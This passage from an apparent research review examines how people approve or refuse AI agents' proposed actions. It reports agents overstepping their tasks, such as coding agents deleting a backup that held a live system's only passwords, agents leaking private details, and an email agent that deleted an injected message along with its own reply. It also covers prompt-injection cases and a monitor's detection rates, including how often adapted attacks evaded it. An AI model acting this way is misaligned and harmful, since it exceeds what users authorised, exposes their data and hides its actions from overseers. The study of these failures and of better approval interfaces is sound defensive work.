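The researchers conclude that designers should aim for "calibrated friction" instead of removing every obstacle from the user's path. They mean interruptions strong enough to break a person's concentration on the task, used where the person can then easily check the problem. They base this on how much the alert's benefit varied between scenarios. With the alert, noticing rose from 6.3% to 40% for the cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for the web search, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the ride prices and from 9.3% to 15% for the email agent. A misspelled word is easy to verify, whereas checking a competitor's fare takes research.

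This reading makes sense, but each alert percentage apparently comes from about 20 people, so the gap between cover letters and ride prices is eight people against three. The idea also has a limit in the email case, where the agent deleted both the attacker's message and its own reply, so even a user alarmed by the alert had little left to check. Showing the reply and its recipient before the agent sent it would have given the user something to judge.

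The claim that users welcome this friction is less well supported. The researchers report that people who saw the interrupting alert rated the experience as the most pleasant, but the high score, 4.59 out of 5, came from people who saw the alert and still missed the attack. Those who noticed the attack gave 3.96.

Participants who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack often reported trusting AI more afterward. One IT professional said the alert had improved "my overall sense of safety". An attack had occurred each time, but the participants' reaction was understandable. A system that checks itself is usually safer than one that doesn't, and a person who sees a warning and then notices nothing wrong has some reason to think the checks are working.

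Two later studies found the same reaction in people using chatbots. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study with 52 participants, some people trusted an AI system more because they took its disclaimer as a sign of honesty and self-awareness. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a second model checked each reply and flagged problems such as overconfidence or invented facts. Most people's trust in chatbots didn't change. Of the five whose trust rose, four attributed this to the reassurance of having the extension or to replies that it hadn't flagged. Once people know that a checker exists, they may read an unflagged reply as an approved one, although the checker can be wrong.

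The reaction seems real but not typical. In the experiment with 2,610 people, labels that explicitly warned of sycophancy slightly lowered trust on average, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. The labels had limited effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed people, which matters more for a designer than the drop in trust.

### From awareness to action

The HAT-Lab researchers also describe an "Awareness-Action Gap", in which people know a task is risky but don't behave more safely. Their main example is a medical report in which the agent exaggerated a patient's depression score. Participants rated this attack the most severe of the nine, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed it only 7.3% of the time. However, in the sample questionnaire, the severity rating comes after an explanation of the manipulation, so it doesn't show what participants knew while working. Across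 the nine scenarios, people actually noticed the more severe attacks somewhat more often.

Other studies give better support for the gap between knowing about a risk and acting on it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) combined interviews with professional software engineers and observed coding sessions. None of the engineers in the sessions put security requirements into their first prompts to an AI assistant, even those who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. Elangovan and colleagues compared a week when the extension's flags were hidden with a week when they were visible. Afterward, 44 of the 45 users said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms. Yet they questioned, fact-checked or corrected the chatbot after 10.8% of visible flags and 8.7% of hidden ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Users also reported doing less checking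 of their own while the extension was running, though only one of the five habits, seeking other viewpoints, fell by a clear margin. Some of them had probably left that checking to the extension.

These were chatbots with ordinary faults, not agents under attack, and general awareness is different from spotting a particular problem. Dissanayake and colleagues studied the latter by recording what programmers did with each of 71 silent defects. In 40 cases the programmer checked something relevant to the task's requirements, and in 35 of those the check produced evidence of the defect. The programmer recognized the defect in 30 and fixed it in 26. Programmers resolved two more defects by other methods. Most of the unfixed defects were never recognized. People who saw the problem usually acted on it, but fixing code was their assigned task, and stopping a useful agent in the middle of a job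 may be harder.

If the weak point is recognition, practice might help more than telling people to be careful. The HAT-Lab researchers propose "security flight simulators", in which people face staged attacks and learn from the ones they miss. Over 90% of participants who noticed an attack under the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but they said this minutes after the event, so it is weak evidence of what they will do. The programmers did check more carefully after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure and only 1 of 11 when a correct result came in between. Only six people were in that second situation, so the speed of the decline is uncertain. More hopefully, the programmers' success rate rose from 27.8% in the first round to 51.4% in the second, after the researchers showed them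 which of their first solutions had failed. They may have learned what kind of mistake to look for, or simply got used to the tasks.

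## Approving actions the user never asked for

Approving an injected action is plainly a mistake, but approving overreach may not be. Suppose an assistant preparing a trip proposes to buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody mentioned. A traveler who clicks "allow" may have overlooked that the pass was never part of the task, may wrongly think the trip requires it, or may like the idea. Only the first two approvals are errors, but the click is the same in all three cases.

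In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents harmless jobs and counted the runs in which an agent overreached by doing something outside the job. When the job was to tidy a folder, three of the four deleted a backup file that held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the agents overreached in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and its underlying model. The fourth, OpenHands, tends to ask before continuing and overreached in 0.2% to 4.5%. Clear instructions also helped. When the researchers removed a passage that spelled out what the agent could touch, Claude Code's rate rose from 0% to 17.1% on otherwise identical tasks. *SNARE* (2026) reports overreach in 19.5% of harmless tasks across 20 combinations of agent and model, though its tasks were designed to provoke it.

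### Task authorization and personal preference

Yan separates two standards for judging an approval. Task authorization is whether the assigned task required the action. Personal preference is whether the user wants the assistant to take that kind of action by itself, ask first or never do it. The two can conflict. A user who has requested a ride to the airport has authorized the booking but may still want to be asked before the assistant spends money. The user may also be delighted with the lounge pass even though it was unauthorized.

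The best argument for scoring approvals by whether the task authorized the action is that this standard is set before the reviewer answers. If any approved action counts as wanted, every approval is correct by definition and no experiment could find a mistake. The argument for scoring by personal preference is that an assistant behaves well when it has a useful idea and asks about it, and it seems odd to count the reviewer's agreement as a failure of protection.

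Whether an action falls within a task is also a matter of judgment. Qu and colleagues count an action as authorized if the prompt allows it "explicitly or implicitly", and implicit permission leaves room for disagreement. When they had 50 runs labeled a second time, the agreement score was 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but people who read the same request still sometimes differed on what it allowed.

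### A simulated day with three ways of giving permission

On August 4 and 5, 2026, Yan recruited people in the United States who did not work in the software industry, and 113 participants remained after exclusions. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a morning of email, a trip to the airport and an evening of tidying up travel plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach. Everyone saw the same plain-language description of each action, with the data, recipient or amount involved, and nothing on the screen marked an action as outside the task.

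The groups differed in how they gave permission. One group allowed or denied all 18 actions. A second group answered only the requests that a model, Claude Sonnet 5, referred to them. The model had judged each action in advance from the task and a neutral description, and could either allow it or refer it. A third group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" before the day began for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside these categories and ran without a request.

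| | Asked about every action | Model referred some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach requests approved | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |
| All overreach blocked, by a person or a rule | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

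The people who answered every request could tell the two kinds of action apart, approving 94.1% of required actions and 40.3% of overreach. Pooling their answers gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about +0.66. They were nearly as sensitive as Omar, the better of the two invented reviewers, but leaned more toward approving. They also did far better than Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, but their job was easier because the instructions compared their role to "supervising a new assistant", the requests were in everyday language, and they had no other work to do.

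In the second group, the model sorted the actions well, asking participants about all seven overreach actions and only three of the required ones. Overreach actions therefore ran only when a person approved them. Participants knew that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, so each request was a mild warning. They still approved overreach about as often as the first group did (the six-point difference could easily be chance). But they refused 54% of the overreach, while the published completion rate implies that they refused only about 15 of the 132 requests for required actions, or 11%.

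### The call to the airport

The results for individual actions show how much the overall rates depend on what counts as overreach.

| Overreach action approved | Asked about every action | Model referred some actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 30 of 34 (88%) | 37 of 44 (84%) | 31 of 31 (100%) |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 22 of 44 (50%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
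| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 12 of 34 (35%) | 16 of 44 (36%) | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Read recent bank transactions | 12 of 34 (35%) | 18 of 44 (41%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Read private messages | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 44 (43%) | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 17 of 44 (39%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 7 of 34 (21%) | 13 of 44 (30%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |
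| All except the airport call | 66 of 204 (32%) | 105 of 264 (40%) | 102 of 168 (61%) |

Of the 34 people in the first group, 30 (88%) approved the unrequested call to the airport, and 21% approved a public post about the trip. Both count equally as overreach, but the call costs the user nothing and reveals little, whereas strangers could learn from the post that the user's home may be empty. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for approving the call, because the group was careful about the other actions. Most who approved it probably thought that confirming a flight was reasonable for a travel assistant.

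Without the call, the first group's unsafe approval rate falls from 40% to 32%, whereas leaving out the public post instead would raise it to 44%. The call could hardly hurt anyone, which is a better reason to drop it than the number of people who approved it. Leaving out the most-approved item always lowers the rate, so dropping it for that reason would be circular. Readers who want agents to keep strictly to their instructions will leave the call in, because an agent that phones people unasked has exceeded its task even if it does no harm.

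Leaving out the airport call barely changes the comparison between groups. Without it, the first group blocked 68% of overreach, the second 60% and the third about 45%, so the gap between the first and third is 22 points instead of 20. Thirty-three of the 35 people with rules approved at least one overreach action, but 31 of them approved the airport call, so that count is weak evidence about riskier actions.

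Approval rates for the remaining six actions are similar. In the first group, as many people approved permanently deleting a record as approved $12 of insurance. With only 34 people, even the difference between 12 approvals and 7 could be due to chance, so the experiment can't show whether people are more careful with actions they can't undo.

### Rules that put off the decision

The third group's rules were supposed to settle decisions in advance, but 114 of the 140 rules were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. The group therefore still received most overreach as requests during the day, and they approved two thirds of it.

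"Ask" was often a sensible choice. Before the task, every participant had said how the assistant should handle two example actions in each category, and in the rules group the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases. A single rule for "send or publish" can't let the assistant answer a dinner invitation and also forbid it to post in public. In 53 of those 66 cases, participants set the rule to "ask". But even when participants had chosen "allow" twice or "never" twice, they set the matching rule in only 11 of 22 cases.

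Both of the day's actions in the private-information category were overreach, so choosing "never" would have blocked them without losing anything useful. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, since they couldn't know which actions would come up that day.

The 66.8% approval rate cannot be compared directly with the 40.3% in the first group. Everyone in the first group judged all seven overreach actions, but people with rules saw an action only if they had chosen "ask" for its category. The 66.8% therefore leaves out people who had chosen "never" for that category, who were probably the most cautious. If every overreach action is counted, 148 of the rules group's 245 ran (60.4%), including 15 that ran automatically under "allow" rules. That is still 20 points above the first group, so the choice of rules probably explains only about six of the 26 points between the two approval rates.

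The reason people approved more after setting rules is unclear. Someone who has told an assistant to ask before spending may take its request for approval as a sign that the safeguard is working, just as some participants in the warning studies felt safer after a warning. Thinking about categories such as "spend money" may also distract people from whether the task called for the purchase. Yan notes that the experiment can't isolate the cause because it compared whole designs that differed in several ways.

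The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11 per person. Answering requests took about 98 seconds, compared with 142 for the first group, but setting the rules took about 31 seconds, so the rules saved little time overall. The saving could add up over many days if people rarely changed their rules. Participants in all three groups reported feeling similarly in control, including the group that blocked the least.

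### Answers that changed

Participants' answers before the task give some evidence about whether these approvals were errors. Of the overreach actions that the rules group was asked to approve, 56 matched an example for which the same person had earlier answered "never". Participants approved 24 of the 56, and 17 of the 35 people approved at least one.

Some of them may have changed their minds once they had a real trip to think about. Another possible explanation is the difference in wording. The earlier question described an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". The request during the day was only to read private messages, and participants had to remember what they had assigned. If that reminder made the difference, at least some of the 24 approvals were oversights.

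Yan ended the session by showing participants the actions that had run and asking whether each was "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". Those answers would help separate regretted approvals from welcome ones, but the paper doesn't report them.

An earlier study of data sharing, *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), separated mistaken beliefs from preferences. It had 203 people train an imaginary assistant. Participants picked the data they thought a task needed, then answered 20 requests to share data, five of which included something unnecessary. When they believed an unnecessary item was needed, they shared it 78% of the time, compared with 89% for items that were needed. When they recognized that it was unnecessary, they still shared it 38% of the time.

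The first figure mostly reflects a mistake about the task, and the second mostly reflects indifference or a preference for sharing, so a better explanation of what the task requires would help only with the first. The figure was 38% even though every question warned that the agent or its tools might collect unnecessary data, and the researchers had asked about privacy beforehand to make people more alert to it. However, the requests were hypothetical, and the researchers themselves decided which data each tool needed.

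### How far the simulated day can be trusted

Yan first assigned participants to the three designs at random, then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was small. These later recruits could differ from the earlier ones. Among the 94 participants left from the first 100 submissions, the rules group blocked 25 points less overreach than the first group, compared with 20 points in the full sample. The extra participants therefore didn't create the result, though the early rules group had only 16 people.

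The shortage is a little suspicious, because random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce groups of 34, 44 and 16. Six of the first 100 people were excluded, but even if all six came from the rules group, a split that uneven would arise only about one time in 40. The application assigned people on arrival and the study counted only finished sessions, so some people may have abandoned the version with the extra setup step. If the least patient people left, those who stayed were probably more careful than average, which would make the weak protection more striking. This is a guess, since the paper gives no drop-out counts.

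After a correction for testing several hypotheses, the difference from the group that answered every request remained significant, but the difference from the model-assisted group narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.068). The evidence that the rules did worse than asking every time is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse than model assistance.

The study also had a single author, so one person wrote the actions, decided which seven were overreach and analyzed the answers. The risk of bias is lower because the analysis plan was public before data collection and the paper prints the wording of all 18 actions, so readers can relabel them, as with the airport call. The result also went against Yan's own design. The plan predicted that rules would take less time than asking about everything and would match people's earlier preferences better than model review, but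 neither prediction held.

Like Anthropic's testers, the participants may have approved actions more readily because they had nothing at stake. They spent about 11 minutes supervising an invented person's day and were paid $10. But a real traveler may want the lounge pass, which a participant has no use for, so real approval rates could be higher or lower.

### Messages that gave away too much

A direct way to tell whether an approval was a mistake or a preference is to explain the consequences afterward and ask whether people mind. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, did this with 300 people in the United States. Each person first wrote a message unaided for one of six everyday tasks, such as updating colleagues on Slack or answering a friend's question about a job. Participants then saw a draft by an AI agent with access to the user's notes, calendar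 or messages, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's, or thought both looked good.

Every agent draft contained sensitive details. In the job scenario, the agent told the friend that a rival candidate's father was in the hospital and that this might affect the rival's interview. The researchers didn't mention privacy until participants had chosen. They then listed the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to disclose each one. Only details that a participant rated at least "somewhat harmful" counted toward the leakage rate, which is the share of those details that a message disclosed, averaged over all participants.

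By this measure, people's own messages leaked 15.7% of the details they considered harmful. After they saw the agent's draft, the rate rose to 38.4% if those who thought both messages looked good would have sent their own, or 55.0% if they would have let the agent's go out. The researchers consider the second case more realistic because an agent's draft gets sent unless the user objects. In all, 48% of participants preferred the agent's draft or liked both.

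To find out why, the researchers sorted participants into six patterns of behavior, leaving four people unclassified.

| Pattern | People | Preferred message | Saw harm in the details afterward | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | Own | Yes | Privacy |
| B | 38 | Own | Yes | Sounded like them |
| C | 22 | Own | No | Sounded like them |
| D | 64 | Agent's, or both | Yes | Useful and detailed |
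| E | 58 | Agent's, or both | No | Useful and detailed |
| F | 29 | Mixed | Yes, but had disclosed them in their own message too | Rarely privacy |

These patterns don't fit the published leakage rates. The 80 people in patterns C and E saw no harm in any of the details, so by the study's definition they leaked nothing. An average of 55.0% over 300 people would require the equivalent of 165 people who leaked everything they considered harmful, but the patterns account for only about 105. The published figure seems to include everyone who accepted the agent's draft, even the 58 people in pattern E. Applying the definition consistently gives a leakage rate of roughly 29% to 35%, still about twice the rate in people's own messages.

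The patterns separate errors from preferences better than the average does. Of the 122 people in patterns D and E, who sided with the agent, 64 later judged that they had made an error. They had mostly kept the harmful details out of their own messages, then accepted a draft that included them. The other 58 saw nothing wrong even after an explanation. So about half of these approvals were oversights and half were preferences, at least in tasks like these. The question about harm may have inflated the first group somewhat, since listing details under a heading about "your financial hardship" encourages people to see a problem.

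People can also reject a message that leaks private information for reasons other than privacy. Of the 145 people who kept their own messages (patterns A to C), only the 85 in pattern A did so to protect someone's privacy. The 60 in patterns B and C mainly wanted the message to sound like themselves. They avoided the leak by chance, and might accept the agent's message if it imitated their style better.

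### When the information belongs to someone else

In some tasks, the user's preference isn't enough to justify the agent's action. One scenario cast participants as a therapist posting on Facebook, and the agent's draft described a named patient's recovery from substance use. At most half of the participants rated any one detail about the patient as harmful, while 74% to 88% did so for each detail in the scenario about their own travel plans. The therapist may be happy with the post, but only the patient can consent to it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that wider social norms should outweigh the user's preferences when the information is about other people.

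Those other people may also want more options than yes or no. In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 169 people nine versions of the same disclosure, which varied in how much detail they gave and how easily a reader could identify the person. Many people accepted a vague version and rejected a detailed one, but an "allow" button on a finished draft gives them no way to approve a vaguer version. Participants who imagined an AI agent sharing the information were less tolerant of names and other identifying details than those who imagined a person sharing it. People therefore may not let an agent tell a friend everything they would tell that friend themselves.

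### Would newer agents change the result?

The six drafts in the 2024 study came from models that are now old. GPT-3.5 wrote two, and GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Llama 70B and Zephyr wrote one each. The researchers chose only drafts that leaked, so the study measures how people respond to a leak, not how often agents cause one. Only 5.7% of the participants had used an AI agent before. Results might differ today, since more experience with agents could make people more alert and better-written drafts could make them less alert.

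Agents built on 2026 models still leak private information. Without safeguards, *AgentPrivArena* (2026) found leak rates from 33.4% for GPT-5.4 to 58.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Telling the models to be careful with private information lowered the average only from 46.8% to 43.0%. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. *SPILLage* (2026) found no oversharing by the browser agents ChatGPT Atlas and Brave, but Perplexity's Comet pasted an entire email about a user's trauma history into a website's search box.

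Privacy leaks by an agent are easy to miss because the agent often completes the task anyway. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-source agent OpenClaw on 240 steps of everyday office and household work and found 87 privacy failures. In 67 of them, the agent had completed the task. A reviewer who checks only whether an invitation went out or an itinerary reached the family would find nothing wrong.

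The same research group ran the closest follow-up with human reviewers. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. Participants had supplied real personal details beforehand and marked the ones they didn't want the others to know. A third of them used an agent with access to all the details, including the marked ones. These people either had to approve every message, had to approve only messages that a second model had flagged as sensitive, or watched without any control.

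Afterward, 62% of those who approved every message recognized that the agent's messages had contained something they had marked as private, compared with 68% of those who approved only flagged messages and 58% of those who approved nothing. The researchers conclude that asking only when there is a risk helps people spot leaks. But the percentages fit groups of 50, in which they would be 31, 34 and 29 people. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that any arrangement works better than another.

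The experiment shows more clearly that more than a third of the people who had to approve every message didn't recognize that the agent was disclosing details they had marked as private minutes earlier. A change of mind about what the task allows can't explain those failures, unless people had stopped caring about the details in the meantime. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so this experiment doesn't settle how people would review a current agent's messages either.

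## What the request shows: arguments, source labels, task reminders and consequences

Some participants in Yan's simulated day approved kinds of actions they had earlier ruled out. A more informative request might have changed some of those answers. But there are several ways to make a request more informative, and a detail that exposes one kind of bad action may not expose another.

### Four additions to a plain request

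Exact arguments are the inputs of the pending tool call, shown in full, such as the recipient's address and the attachment's name. A task reminder repeats the user's original request or restriction beside the proposed action. A source label shows where an instruction or value came from, such as the user or a web page. A consequence statement describes in a sentence what the action will cause, given the earlier steps.

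In the invoice case from the opening section, the auditor was supposed to get only summary totals, but a vendor's hidden instructions led the agent to fill report.csv with raw invoice rows.

| Addition | Question it answers | In the invoice request |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arguments | What will run? | Send report.csv to the auditor's address |
| Task reminder | What did I ask for and rule out? | Summary totals only |
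| Source label | Who supplied this? | The user named the auditor, but the vendor's note prompted the copying |
| Consequence statement | What will the result be? | The auditor will receive raw invoice rows |

Exact arguments don't help here, because nothing in them looks wrong. A task reminder might prompt a careful reviewer to open the file, but it doesn't show what the file contains. A source label could mislead the reviewer. If the request labels only the recipient, the label will truthfully read "from you" and make the email look safer. A useful label would have to be on the earlier step that filled the file. The consequence statement shows that the rows would go to the auditor, but a reviewer who has forgotten the restriction may still see nothing wrong with sending them. In this case the reviewer needs both the consequence statement and the task reminder.

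Different additions help with other wrong actions. A task reminder would help a traveler see that nobody had requested the airport lounge pass. If the agent has picked the wrong contact named Marsh, showing the full email address would probably help most, because only the user knows which address belongs to the landlord.

Few products show more than the proposed action's arguments. Wang and colleagues compared approval requests across products as of April 2026. By default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus asked for permission with almost no context, while Claude Code printed the raw command, which a technical user can judge but many others can't. Some requests in Google's Gemini CLI included an explanation of the risk. The most detailed displays, such as a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit, accompanied approvals of file changes and whole plans, but most requests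 concerned a single command and showed it on one line.

### Eighty reviewers and four interfaces

In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues published an experiment that added information to the request in steps. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups of 20 but don't say whether they did so randomly. Each person judged six malicious and six legitimate proposals involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions.

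One group saw a plain request with a short description of the action. A second group also saw the exact arguments. A third saw the arguments, the user's original restriction and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth used the researchers' own design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which contains the same facts as the third interface, arranged differently.

The ledger quotes the user's restriction at the top. Below it, the file's history appears beside a card showing the tool, file and recipient. A consequence statement appears directly above the buttons. In the invoice case, it begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that the pending action would send that file to the approved auditor. The ledger highlights the logged events behind the statement, and the reviewer can open them. The researchers left participants to judge whether the action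 was a violation, because including a verdict would have given the ledger group a fact that the log group lacked.

| | Plain request | Exact arguments | Restriction and log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious proposals approved | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 29 of 120 (24.2%) |
| Legitimate proposals approved | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
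| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| c | +0.75 | +0.56 | +0.35 | +0.19 |
| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload rating (0–100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The d′ and c values are calculated from each group's pooled answers, using the formulas in the opening section. Participants who saw the plain request refused 45.0% of malicious proposals and 8.3% of legitimate ones, so d′ is z(0.450) − z(0.083) = −0.13 + 1.38, or about 1.26. Those who saw the ledger refused 75.8% and 14.2%, so d′ is 0.70 + 1.07, or 1.77.

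Participants with the ledger were therefore better at telling malicious proposals from legitimate ones, and they also leaned less toward approving. If the plain-request group had kept its d′ of 1.26 but become wary enough to refuse 14.2% of legitimate proposals, as the ledger group did, it would have caught about 57% of the malicious ones, compared with the ledger group's 76%. By this rough estimate, wariness would explain about 12 of the 31 points by which the catch rate rose, and better discrimination the other 19.

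The gain in discrimination is less certain than that calculation suggests. Even if all the decisions are independent, the rise of 0.52 in d′ has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could explain it. The fall in c is about four times its standard error. Pooling adds some doubt because it treats 20 people with different habits as one reviewer.

The plain-request group reached a d′ of 1.26 even though its interface gave no hint of what was in report.csv, probably because a third of the malicious proposals were local violations, which don't depend on a file's history. If this group saw the same mix as the others, it judged 40 local and 80 cumulative violations. Even if it caught every local one, it must have refused at least 14 of the cumulative ones (17.5%), about twice its refusal rate for legitimate proposals. The figures are consistent with the group catching most of the local violations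 and few of the cumulative ones.

### What the extra information cost

Reviewers who saw the restriction and history took at least twice as long per decision as those who saw a plain request, and they rated the work much more demanding. The ledger cut the median time from 38.6 seconds to 33.2, probably because participants didn't have to trace the file's history themselves, but it barely changed their workload ratings. Yan's participants answered 18 requests in 142 seconds, about 8 seconds each, which is half the time volunteers here spent on the plainest request. People with their own work to finish might not spend half a minute on each request.

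Another drawback is that the ledger group refused 17 legitimate proposals, against 10 with the plain request. The ledger group also caught 37 more malicious proposals, but half of the proposals in the experiment were malicious. If one request in 1,000 were harmful and people kept the same refusal rates, the ledger would lead to about 58 more needless refusals per 1,000 requests and stop 0.3 more harmful actions, or nearly 190 needless refusals for each additional harmful action stopped. In practice, people would probably refuse far fewer requests of both kinds when harm is rare, which would reduce both the drawback and the benefit.

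The researchers also report that the ledger group's confidence was better calibrated. They measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. But the score also improves when people answer more questions correctly. A group that was right 77.5% of the time and always gave 77.5% as its confidence would score 0.174. At the ledger group's accuracy of 80.8%, the same strategy would score 0.155. Greater accuracy alone therefore explains 0.019 of the 0.021 difference, and the ledger group was probably no better at judging its own reliability. The ledger didn't make people overconfident, which is a known risk of tools that make errors easier to find.

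### How much the arrangement of the facts matters

Together, the additions lowered unsafe approvals from 55.0% to 24.2%, a drop that would arise by chance less than one time in 20 even if each person's six answers to malicious proposals counted as only one. The effect of each step is less certain. Hossain and colleagues modeled only the last step, from the log to the ledger, allowing for differences between participants and scenarios. They estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. If the uncertainty in that estimate follows a roughly normal curve, the chance that the ledger helped at all is about 90%. They estimate that legitimate approvals fell by 1.7 points, with an interval from a fall of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5.

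That last comparison matters most for the researchers' argument that designers should organize evidence for the reviewer instead of merely exposing it. Participants made 37 fewer unsafe approvals with the ledger than with the plain request. Showing them the arguments, the restriction and the log accounted for 27 of those, and the rearrangement and the consequence statement accounted for only 10. On these figures, a company that gave reviewers the complete facts in a plain list would get about three quarters of the benefit without needing software that writes correct statements, but its reviewers would spend more time reading.

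A smaller experiment was too easy to show whether the arrangement of information matters. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), ten experienced developers reviewed proposed software changes in three text formats with the same facts. One format contained loose source fragments, another arranged them in a cross-linked ledger, and the third added the paths between related items. Nobody approved an unsafe change in any of the 60 responses. Each developer judged the same two cases in every format, so they could reuse an answer from one format in the others. Both cases also called for intervention, so the test couldn't show whether a format made people reject sound changes. The researchers conclude that distinguishing the formats will require harder, less summarized cases.

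### Was it the reminder or the log?

In the study with 80 volunteers, the third interface added the user's restriction and the log at the same time. Unsafe approvals fell by 10.8 points, but the study can't show how much each addition contributed. The restriction might have caused the whole drop by prompting people to check what a file contained, or the log might have caused it by mentioning raw rows, which could look suspicious whatever the user had said. People may also have needed both, as a reviewer in the invoice case does. Testing a version with the restriction but no log would have separated these explanations.

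The volunteers were enforcing a restriction that somebody else had written, whereas real users would be enforcing their own. The first two interfaces didn't display the restriction, and Hossain and colleagues don't make clear whether those two groups could read it anywhere else. If they couldn't, the third interface gave its group information that real users would already have, and the gain would overstate the value of a reminder. However, a real user may have typed the restriction an hour earlier, in the middle of a long message, and forgotten it.

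The researchers did test the history and the restriction separately for the software behind the ledger, which they call a monitor. With both, it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. Without the user's restriction, it detected 30, and its false alarms on legitimate actions rose from 5 to 15 out of 120. Without its record of the accumulated effects of earlier steps, it detected 16. The software needed both, but people may depend less on a stated restriction, because they can guess from common sense that an outside auditor shouldn't receive certain files.

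### Dependencies across several steps

In most kinds of scenario, participants approved fewer malicious proposals with the ledger than with the log. In 12-step workflows, where the log is longest, they approved 13 of 60 with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. Across all cumulative violations, they approved 22 of 80 with the ledger and 29 of 80 with the log. For local violations, they approved 7 of 40 and 10 of 40.

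The exception was violations that depend on a chain of steps, such as when an agent copies invoice rows into a spreadsheet, pastes the spreadsheet into a draft and exports the draft as a PDF. Participants approved 7 of 30 such proposals with each interface. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and propose adding a small diagram of where the file came from or a step-by-step account.

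That explanation is reasonable, but the result could also be due to chance. The ledger group approved these chains at about the same rate (23%) as the other malicious proposals (22 of 90, or 24%). The log group approved them less often (23%) than the rest (32 of 90, or 36%). It would be odd if chains of several steps were the easiest cases to work out from a log, so the log group's low rate probably reflects the small number of decisions. With 30 decisions per group, the ledger could have had an advantage of 10 points or more on these cases that did not appear in the results.

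### The monitor behind the statement

During the experiment, every consequence statement was correct because the researchers had prepared the scenarios. In a working product, software would have to produce the statements. The researchers' monitor records the tool calls that the agent actually issues and ignores the agent's own account of them. It also keeps track of how files derive from one another. If the agent writes a file z′ after reading the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the monitor gives the new file the ancestry of all of them:

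L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources from which z descends. The rule is deliberately cautious because the monitor can't detect which inputs the agent actually copied. Under this rule, ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, since a proper report of summary totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor must also use the recorded operations to distinguish adding up the rows from copying them. It then compares the pending action's likely effect with the user's restriction and reports that the action is allowed, that it is a violation, or that the evidence is incomplete.

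In a test with 120 prepared violations, the monitor identified 107 (89.2%), missed 7 and reported incomplete evidence for 6. It did better on local violations (38 of 40) than on cumulative ones (69 of 80), which reviewers most need help with. It caught only 60 of the 80 cumulative violations against attacks adapted to evade it, and 51 when part of the record was missing.

The monitor's misses could cancel the ledger's advantage. If reviewers approved 24.2% of the violations that the monitor explained and all 13 of those it missed or couldn't judge, they would approve 32.4% overall, about the same as the log group's 32.5%. Reviewers might do better than this worst case, because they would still see the log and the restriction. But people who are used to the screen pointing out problems may stop looking for the ones it misses, much as some chatbot users relaxed once a checker was running. Hossain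 and colleagues recommend an experiment with deliberately wrong or incomplete statements to measure how many reviewers notice.

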